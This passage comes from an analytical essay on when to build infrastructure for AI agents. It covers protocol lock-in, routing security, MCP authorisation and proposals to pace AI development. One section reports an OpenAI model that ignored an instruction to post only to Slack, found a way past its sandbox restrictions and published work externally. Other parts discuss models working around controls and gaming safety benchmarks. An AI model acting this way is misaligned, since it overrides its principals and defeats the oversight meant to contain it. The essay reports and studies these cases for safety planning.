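Continuity would still help a company that used every generation of agents in turn. It would see the barrier fail occasionally with agents that make 100 attempts, and could repair it before agents that make 10,000 arrived. A company that skipped the generations in between would get no such warning, and many companies do skip some because they use an older model for a while before upgrading. The steps between models can also be large. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. How well experience carries over depends on both the size of these steps and how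 steeply the failure rate rises, and for most failures nobody has measured how steeply it rises.

Gradual progress also addresses only one of Wentworth's concerns. Even if models improve smoothly, people can miss a fault that they have hidden from themselves or one that takes ten years to show.

### A model that did not give up

One case allows a test of both views. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company then let a limited number of its staff use the model under monitoring.

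Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. The new model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour it found a way past the restrictions on outside access and published its work. Less persistent models had found no way out and abandoned that part of the task.

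OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but nobody could undo the disclosure because other people working on the benchmark had already seen the training technique in it. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, though the disclosure did little harm.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. The older controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

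To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI gave no failure rates. A safeguard designed around known failures should also do well when those failures recur, so the rerun is much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

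OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face one day after publishing this account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later explained that the break-in happened during evaluations that the company's monitors did not cover.

### Why both sides can claim the case

The long-running model is close to an ideal example for supporters of early deployment. Real use exposed a failure that tests had missed, while few people had access and the damage was small. OpenAI itself wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If it had held the model back until its tests were complete, it would not yet have known that it needed a test for this failure.

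People who favour waiting can point to OpenAI's experience with earlier models. It had been deploying models and learning from them for years, and few organisations knew more about weaker agents, but that experience had not led it to test how persistent the next one would be. Restrictions that had been adequate for earlier models were inadequate for this one from the start. If the new model had inherited access to customers' bank accounts, a customer might have been the first to notice a problem.

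Both readings are correct because they concern different models. Using the new model revealed behavior that using its predecessors had not. The case therefore supports early, careful use of each new model and counts against giving it its predecessor's permissions by default.

It is also a poor precedent for opening infrastructure to the public, because OpenAI could read the model's reasoning, pause its work, retrain it and choose who used it. A bank that accepts agents built by other companies can usually do none of these things. It sees the requests those agents send to its systems, and its main remedy is to refuse them.

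In Wentworth's terms, the loop worked because people could see what had gone wrong. In another incident, the model wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was working around a control. A model that concealed this would have been much harder to catch. Wentworth also warns that training may remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. OpenAI did train its model after the incidents, and found that better results on the new tests were associated with safer behaviour in actual use. This is reassuring about misbehaviour that the monitors can detect, but a model that had learned to avoid detection would produce the same result.

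*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as a problem for the whole field. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to game the benchmarks. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

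### When weakness is the main safeguard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Two months later, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

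The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

This judgment matters for infrastructure because it includes the reason the risk was low. If the risk was low because agents lacked the skill to cause harm, rather than because safeguards were strong, it could rise as more capable agents arrive. The models that Anthropic assessed dated from mid-July, and the review appeared in late October. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best time horizons would have nearly doubled between those dates.

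Anthropic's argument relies partly on lessons from earlier models carrying over to newer ones. Its report concludes that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. The first of its four grounds is experience with earlier Anthropic models, which by itself supports only "unlikely". The others are experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. Together these are stronger evidence than past experience alone, but they add less to one another if the same mistake could undermine them all. For example, if models behave differently when they recognise a test, people could misjudge both the old models and the new one. The report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and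 tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

Developers could partly address this by stating which agents an assessment covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier assessment in which Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope. A bank could similarly approve access for agents up to a certain level of ability and review any stronger agent as a new application.

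That requires telling when a model has passed the limit, which is becoming harder. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top to be told apart. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with much less access to the models will find it even harder to notice when its old lessons no longer apply.

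### Lessons that last and lessons that expire

A lesson is likely to last if it concerns the people and institutions around an agent, and likely to expire if it depends on something the agent cannot do. By this standard, experience with weak agents should remain useful for deciding:

- Who is liable. If a shop and a bank work out who pays when an agent orders 400 seats instead of four, the rule depends on who gave the instruction and who accepted it, so it can survive a change of model. The amounts may not. A stronger agent could cause a loss larger than the responsible company can pay, so insurance and spending limits need regular review.

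- How to report a problem, and to whom. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in July. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also cautions that "Future incidents may not resemble this one", which is a good reason to practise the procedure rather than memorise the last failure. Reporting rules should include tests and near misses. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require reports only of a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, and only outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

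- How to revoke access. A bank that has practised with weak agents will know which credentials exist, who can cancel them and which services stop working when they do. It will need the same knowledge for strong agents, though it may have to act faster. The list will also be incomplete if an agent has obtained credentials that nobody gave it.

- Which actions nobody can reverse. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but it cannot make people forget a published document. This is true whether the agent that published it was clever or clumsy.

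Experience with weak agents is a much poorer guide to:

- How strong a barrier must be. A barrier that has stopped every agent so far may have faced only agents that gave up. Its record should count for little until someone has attacked it with at least the skill and persistence expected of the next model.

- How much human checking is enough. A person who reviews one action in 20 may catch most of a weak agent's mistakes, because they are frequent and obvious. A stronger agent may make fewer mistakes but spread a harmful plan over hundreds of steps that each look normal. Response times expire too. After its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and a faster agent can do more damage in the same half hour.

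- What a passed test permits. A test written for agents that work for ten minutes may not include anything that goes wrong on the third day. Once models score near the top, a pass no longer shows how far beyond the test they can go.

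## How institutions adapt and standards become hard to change

Rules about who pays for an agent's mistakes, or who can cancel its credentials, can outlast the agents that prompted them. A bank's lawyers, auditors and fraud staff may need years to settle such rules, while its engineers can connect to a shared protocol in weeks. When people build early, institutions slowly begin adapting to agents, while the first protocols slowly become standards that are hard to leave. The outcome depends largely on whether people discover a protocol's flaws while they can still change it.

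### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm from AI, given which capabilities exist and how widely they spread, so retraining a model or restricting its release doesn't count. The paper describes a chain of events in which developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps.

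Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personal emails that trick a company's employees into giving access to secret designs. The company can help avoid the attack by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training employees to recognise such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. To remedy a theft that succeeds anyway, Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the designs can't rely on them.

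Only some of this requires real agents to practise on. The table sorts several measures by how far people could prepare them without any.

| Measure | Purpose | Preparation without real agents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing agents certain accounts | Avoidance | Easy |
| Laws against harmful uses | Avoidance | Mostly possible, though lawmakers may miss uses that nobody has seen |
| Human approval of high-stakes actions | Defence | Partly possible, but reviewers need to see what agents really submit |
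| Detection of fraud by agents | Defence | Difficult without records of normal agent traffic |
| Backups for a failed service | Remedy | Easy, because staff can switch the service off in a drill |
| Compensation for victims | Remedy | Possible for the rules, difficult for insurance prices |

Defence benefits most from real use, because a fraud team has to know what an ordinary purchase by an agent looks like before it can recognise a strange one. An order for 40 phone chargers at three in the morning would be suspicious from a person but may be normal for an agent that restocks a shop. Remedies need real agents much less. Cities can practise restarting a power grid without waiting for an attack, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. They also cite two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread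 widely.

The paper treats the spread of AI as something to live with, but its emphasis on adaptation doesn't determine whether building infrastructure or restricting agents should come first. Chan and colleagues count agent infrastructure, such as a payment check, as one kind of adaptation. The paper also includes limiting an AI system's access to the resources it would need to cause harm, so a bank that refuses to open accounts for agents is adapting too.

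### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress does. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Adaptation can be very slow. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

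Slow organisations have a reason to start early. A bank that needs three years to train its staff and rewrite its contracts can't wait for strong agents to arrive before it begins. But slow organisations are also slow to protect themselves. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

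The two accounts are compatible if the early uses are the easy ones, or if the obstacles have weakened since 2025. But if organisations now adopt agents quickly and protect themselves slowly, building early widens the gap between adoption and protection, and helps only those organisations that spend the extra time on safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would investigate which parts of a trial could safely go faster. A bank could do the same with its approval of new procedures. If a new fraud rule waits nine months for a committee to meet, agents may have changed so much that the rule is out of date before anyone uses it. The bank could shorten that wait without making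 the rule worse.

### Why people stay with a bad standard

A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one. Economists call this a network effect, and it applies to any protocol that two parties must share. The effect helps a popular protocol grow faster and later makes it harder for better rivals to replace it. This leads to lock-in, where users stay with a standard because leaving puts them at a disadvantage unless many others leave too.

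Suppose a shop earns $100 a day through a protocol that all its trading partners use. A safer protocol would bring in $120 a day if all of them used it, because the shop would lose less to fraud, and it would cost $4 a day to run. Let s be the share of partners that have adopted the safer protocol.

If everyone can run only one protocol, the shop gains by switching when 120s − 4 > 100(1 − s), or when s, the share that has already switched, exceeds about 47 percent. Nobody wants to switch before that point, so perhaps nobody does, even though everyone would be better off if they all switched.

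If everyone can run both protocols, the shop keeps its old business and pays $4 a day to earn up to $20 more, in proportion to the share of partners that have adopted the safer protocol. It comes out ahead once that share passes 20 percent. If the partners' software already understands the safer protocol, the shop gains $16 a day even if it is the only one to adopt it.

Lock-in can also preserve a design that suits its owner. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company that depends on advertising revenue might prefer a communication protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements. Large companies have an advantage in setting such standards because they can get partners to adopt them. For example, Google worked with a number of large enterprises to introduce Agent2Agent, its protocol for exchanging messages between agents. A smaller developer with a better protocol might never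 reach enough users to compete.

### Route claims that nobody could check

The internet consists of many separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) explains that BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements. A network can announce a route to somebody else's addresses, by accident or on purpose, and other networks may accept it and pass it on.

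On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and took it down in much of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* describes how this happened. YouTube had announced a route to a block of 1,024 addresses. At 18:47 UTC, Pakistan Telecom announced a route to 256 of them, and its provider, PCCW Global, forwarded the announcement to other networks. Routers prefer the route to the smaller block, so they started sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. The false route reached its widest spread within two minutes.

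YouTube responded after 80 minutes. It first announced the same 256 addresses, which recovered part of the traffic. It then announced them as two blocks of 128, but these more specific routes still reached far fewer networks. The diversion ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

Engineers were already working on a remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which networks may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that don't match. The internet's main standards body adopted RPKI in 2012. According to Testart and colleagues, these records covered 12 percent of the address blocks in use under IPv4, the older addressing system, in January 2019 and 52 percent in August 2024. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), which measures the share of all blocks with a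 valid record, reports a rise from 54.0 percent in September 2025 to 70.3 percent a year later.

More than 18 years after the YouTube outage, nearly a third of blocks still lack this protection. At first, networks had little reason to adopt it, because a signed record does nothing unless other networks check it, and checking achieves little if few records exist. But by 2024 almost all of the largest carriers were rejecting false routes, so a network gained protection as soon as it published its records, and many still hadn't published them.

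Testart and colleagues found that small networks struggled with the extra work, while universities and government bodies knew less about RPKI and had fewer reasons to adopt it. Some organisations had passed addresses on to others, which made it legally and technically harder to sign for those addresses. The share of IPv4 blocks covered ranged from 28 percent in Africa to 73 percent in the region that includes Europe and the Middle East. Wolff (2024), in *Why is Routing Security Adoption Moving So Slowly?*, attributes these differences to each of the five regional registries setting up its own process.

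Most of the recent jump came from China, where IPinfo found that the share of the country's IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7 to 83.0 percent in a year. Outside China, the share rose by about five percentage points, much as it had the year before. A few state-owned carriers control much of China's address space, so a few decisions could probably produce most of such a change. Progress is slower where thousands of small organisations must each act.

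Where networks use RPKI, it works well against the kind of error that took down YouTube. IPinfo checked how many of the internet's public monitoring points could see each route. A typical valid route reached 596 of them, and a typical invalid route reached two.

But the repair is incomplete, and attackers have exploited the gap. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes an operation that began in June with false claims to 13 blocks of Chinese carriers' addresses. In July the attackers began naming the true owner of the addresses and forging the path to it instead. One snapshot showed forged paths for 1,294 China Mobile blocks. RPKI's records of who owns which addresses can't expose a forged path. Engineers have designed checks for paths, but *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) found that networks make little or no use of them.

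Adding security late also made it complicated. Each network that checks routes has to collect records from a tree of repositories, and if one repository is unavailable, it can cut off every repository below it. *Pruning the Tree* (2025) found that inessential processing took up more than half of the time spent validating the records. The paper also says that coming late had an advantage, because RPKI's designers could learn from problems in older security systems, and they required every network to check a list of cancelled certificates.

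### Why HTTPS spread faster

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages unencrypted, so whoever runs a café's wireless network can read or alter the pages customers load. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to show the browser that it has reached the right domain. Browsers have supported HTTPS since the mid-1990s, but for about 20 years most websites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates, reported that the share of page loads using HTTPS then rose from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020.

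Adopting HTTPS matches the case in the shop example where one party can gain by moving alone. Visitors' browsers already supported HTTPS, so a website didn't have to wait for anyone else. Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, then removed most of the expense and effort by offering free certificates and supporting software that installed and renewed them automatically.

A handful of browser and search companies also put pressure on millions of websites to stop using unencrypted HTTP. Google started giving encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search rankings in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled every HTTP page "Not secure". The major browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over encrypted connections.

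The largest internet carriers can't push networks towards RPKI as gently as a browser can warn its users, because a browser can display a warning and still show the page, while a carrier can only accept a route or drop it. If carriers dropped every route without a signed record, they would cut off nearly a third of address blocks. They therefore accept these routes. IPinfo found that a typical route without a record travels as far as a valid one, so its owner notices no disadvantage.

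HTTPS shows that a visitor has reached a particular domain, but it doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest, since fraudsters can get certificates too. Leaving HTTP available during the transition also let attackers keep visitors on the unencrypted version, so engineers had to add a way for websites to make browsers refuse unencrypted connections.

The companies that make the most popular agents could do what the browser makers did. If they blocked their agents from using tools that lacked certain protections, toolmakers would have a strong reason to add those protections. This would work less well for open-source agents such as OpenClaw, whose owners can remove the restriction.

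### Adding authorisation to the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, is a more recent case of adding security after launch. Anthropic released it in November 2024. To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer writes an MCP server that offers actions such as finding a free hour or creating a meeting. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server on the internet to check which user an agent was acting for and what that user had allowed. This mattered less for the many early servers that ran on the user's own computer.

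| Date | Change to authorisation in MCP |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Launch without a standard method |
| March 2025 | A method based on OAuth, which gives software a limited token in place of a password |
| June 2025 | A clear division between servers that offer tools and services that issue tokens, and tokens tied to one server |
| November 2025 | Easier ways for agents' software to identify itself to an unfamiliar server and to request further permissions when needed |

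The March version gave a tool's server the added job of issuing tokens, which worked badly for companies with a central login system. The June version let the central system issue them. It also addressed an attack in which a malicious server receives a user's token and presents it to another service, such as the user's email. An agent's software now has to name the intended server when it requests a token, and a server has to reject tokens meant for others.

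MCP's developers fixed its lack of an authorisation method within four months of its release, whereas BGP had been in use for more than two decades when RPKI became a standard. Each MCP connection also begins by establishing which version of the protocol both sides will use, so developers can introduce a new version without making everyone switch on the same day.

Adoption took longer. MCP leaves authorisation optional, and old servers can keep working without it. In 2025 the security company Astrix examined more than 5,000 open-source MCP servers and found that 8.5 percent used OAuth, while about half relied on long-lived keys. The low OAuth figure exaggerates the problem, because servers on a user's own computer aren't supposed to use OAuth. The long-lived keys are more worrying, because a stronger agent could inherit the standing access they give, and a new version of the protocol doesn't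 cancel them.

The history of MCP gives some support to both sides. Early use showed within months that the first method of authorisation suited companies poorly, and Anthropic could change it while the protocol was still young. But it was clear before the public launch that a remote tool should check who is calling, and OAuth was already more than a decade old. Leaving it out allowed developers to build servers without it, and somebody has to repair or retire each one.

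### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

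An unused payment protocol reveals little about how shops, customers and criminals would behave, so waiting to release it doesn't resolve the uncertainty. Releasing it to everyone shows the effects just as they become hardest to correct.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover soon and undo easily. In agent infrastructure, how easy a mistake is to undo depends on how many parties have to make changes together. A bank that sets a spending limit of $200 for agents can lower it to $50 in an afternoon. But if the payment format that shops and banks use has no place to record which agent made a purchase, adding one may require thousands of companies to update their software, so the mistake could last for decades.

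Shared formats deserve more care before release and should include ways to change them afterwards. Version numbers help, and so does a date after which everyone rejects the old version. Chan and colleagues also stress the need for procedures to update infrastructure. But a shop may hesitate to spend $50,000 connecting to a payment protocol that could expire in a year, and people learn little from a protocol that few shops adopt.

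The dilemma is also a poor excuse for foreseeable mistakes. The lack of checks in BGP and the first version of MCP was visible in their designs. Delaying a release to fix such faults is much easier to justify than delaying it until nobody can think of anything else that might go wrong.

### An agent economy by default

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, worry about entire markets that nobody designed. They expect agents to trade with one another at a scale and speed that people can't directly supervise, and they call a linked set of such markets a "sandbox economy".

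An agent economy can form by accident or by design, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable, depending on how much events on one side affect the other. The boundary would be almost impermeable if agents could spend only credits that had no value outside a test, but it is highly permeable if they pay from their users' bank accounts. The paper argues that current trends lead to a large agent economy that forms by accident and is probably permeable, and that people should design its markets deliberately.

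High permeability could allow a crisis among agents to spread. The paper's main precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden and severe fall in the stock market. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents. Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to negotiate very quickly for their users. Early studies suggest that more capable agents get better deals, so people who could afford the best agents would gain a little in each of very many transactions.

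A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation from their failures. Suppose 100,000 people each give an agent $50 in agent credits, and a fault makes every agent spend everything at once. The direct loss can't exceed $5 million. If each agent could instead draw on a bank account holding $4,000, the limit would be $400 million. The insulation is only partial because agents can't buy anything useful unless people can exchange the credits for ordinary money. Regulators would then have to supervise the exchange.

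Other safeguards can make a boundary less permeable. The flight booking of November 2026 used an ordinary payment card, which would be highly permeable on its own, but the traveller had to approve each purchase. Requiring approval would slow a chain reaction among agents, provided people read what they approve.

No single company can choose how permeable the whole economy will be. If one bank insists that agents use a separate currency, its customers can take their agents to a bank that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, and it makes the default hard to change. It also makes the first payment systems important, because once shops and banks have connected agents to ordinary accounts, each would lose business by being the first to disconnect them.

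The paper assumes that an agent economy is coming and discusses only how to build it. Its researchers work at Google, which also makes agents, so they may find that assumption natural. People who favour waiting can reject it for payments while accepting it for other activities, because agents can exchange messages without anyone's permission but can't open a bank account unless a bank agrees. The paper partly supports this distinction by suggesting that high-risk sectors might require agents to pass tests in a sealed-off environment first, while low-risk sectors might not.

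### When agents become costly to switch off

Even an organisation that could leave a protocol or reverse a permission may no longer be able to do without agents. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, and 20 clerks handle 50 each. The shop brings in an agent, which soon handles 900 a day, and keeps two clerks for the other 100. If the shop then discovers a dangerous fault and suspends the agent for five working days, 4,500 customers will be left waiting for an answer. The manager will be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone understands the fault.

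OpenAI could easily pause its long-running model because few people used it. A bank would also be technically able to stop its agents, but it would have far more reason to keep them running if a million customers relied on them to pay their bills.

Bernardi and colleagues describe how such reliance could grow without anyone intending harm. Institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. As the systems become more capable, their work becomes harder for people to check, so institutions use AI auditors as well. If an organisation at this point had to switch off all its AI, it would lose its auditors along with its agents.

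A company can depend on agents without depending on one supplier. Standard protocols such as MCP have the advantage of letting it replace a faulty model with a competitor's. But the replacement may have the same weakness, and if computing power is as scarce as it was in 2026, other suppliers may not have enough capacity for every company that needs to switch at once.

Backups help here, as they do against other failures. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of hospitals, which keep backup power for when the grid fails. The shop could keep more clerks than it normally needs and run without its agent for one day each quarter. These trials would take up about 1.6 percent of working days and would show how many requests the clerks can still handle and which tasks nobody remembers how to do. Competition discourages this, because a rival that keeps no spare clerks has lower costs until something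 goes wrong.

Waiting postpones dependence but may not make it less severe. A weak agent introduced early takes over a few tasks at a time, and the people who used to do them are still there to take them back. An agent introduced years later might be able to do most of a department's work within a month, and the institution could disband the department before it has ever practiced working without the agent.

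## Delay and staged building in practice

A bank can keep agents out until its safeguards are ready, but it can't make other banks do the same. Its customers may move to a rival that lets their agents pay bills, and independent developers may publish tools that get around its refusal. A delay therefore lasts only if those who control access have a reason to keep withholding it.

### What a company gains or loses by waiting

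Suppose two banks are deciding whether to let agents make payments. If only one does, it takes $20 million a year in business from the other. If both do, each gains $10 million a year from new business, and if both wait, nothing changes. A bank that allows this must also pay for some of the agents' failures, such as fraud and mistaken transfers. The table shows how each bank's best choice depends on that cost.

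| Yearly cost of failures to each bank | Best choice for one bank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | Admit agents, whatever the other does | Both admit agents and profit |
| $10–20 million | Admit agents, whatever the other does | Both admit agents and lose money |
| $20–30 million | Do what the other does | Both wait, or both admit agents and lose money |
| Over $30 million | Wait, whatever the other does | Both wait |

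At $15 million, the banks face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by admitting agents whatever the other does, so both admit them and lose $5 million a year, when they would have lost nothing if both had waited. At $25 million, they face a stag hunt, in which each bank will wait if it trusts the other to wait.

Only the costs that the banks pay affect their choice. If failures cost $25 million per bank but customers and shops bear $20 million of that, both banks will admit agents and make a profit. A law that made banks repay the victims could slow the banks down without setting a date for admitting agents. The banks could also agree to wait together, but competitors who jointly withhold a service may break antitrust law, so they would probably need a regulator's permission.

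### Tools that anyone can publish

Independent developers can publish an agent without a bank's agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. The models that run such agents are also widely available. Bengio and colleagues say open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a leading developer refuses to sell a model to risky customers, those customers may have to wait only months for a similar open-weight one.

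Reid and colleagues describe how control weakens as agents spread. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When several organisations share a platform, each depends on rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action. A delay is easiest to enforce within a single organisation and hardest on the open internet.

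Delay is most practical for accounts and payment routes, because only institutions can grant them. But even if a bank refuses to serve agents, customers can still give an agent their own passwords. To keep agents out, the bank needs a way to recognise them, so even a policy of waiting requires some protective infrastructure.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, many of the people who build AI models asked for a way to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan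 that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone follows the same rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it, but most of their employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

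Some critics thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected to its opening line that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether it had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development immediately.

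Others thought slowing down was the greater danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would be expensive for people far outside the industry.

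### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, doubts that developers and countries are necessarily in a prisoner's dilemma. In an essay on restraint in AI development, he imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50 percent if one country builds it alone, and 60 percent if its rival builds it first. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, but if its rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points.

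We can measure how strong the reason to hold back is by valuing extinction at 0, a world that the country leads at 1, and a world that its rival leads at v. We assume that going slowly produces a world halfway between the last two. Rushing against a patient rival is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so holding back is better whenever v is above about 0.11. With these illustrative numbers, rushing makes sense only for a country that thinks its rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction.

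This is a stag hunt, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If American officials assume China will never pause, they will not pause either, which gives Chinese officials less reason to pause. But Carlsmith points out that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush regardless of what its rival does. He supports preparing to slow down but warns that an international agreement could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

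Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, thinks the danger is now great enough for a company to stop alone. As thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports, he argued in August that if one laboratory stops, others will find it easier to stop too. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, proposed an industry group with a limited exemption from antitrust law. The group would fund independent evaluations, monitor how companies use their unreleased models and enforce coordinated delays. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI similarly urged the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

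The US government has already held models back. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency, which leaves companies with little idea of when the government will intervene again.

### Slower models and later infrastructure

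The statement is about how fast models improve, and it doesn't mention accounts, payment routes or any other way for agents to act. Slowing model improvement and delaying infrastructure are separate decisions, and either could happen without the other.

Slower model progress would still help people protect their systems, because agents would improve less while engineers tested each safeguard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar reason for pacing, saying it might provide "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities.

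But the signatories may not want much of a slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that most of the signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. They want to prevent the extreme acceleration that could follow once AI automates AI research. If pacing achieves only that, a bank should plan for less time between generations of agents than it has now.

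### Proposals to prohibit full autonomy

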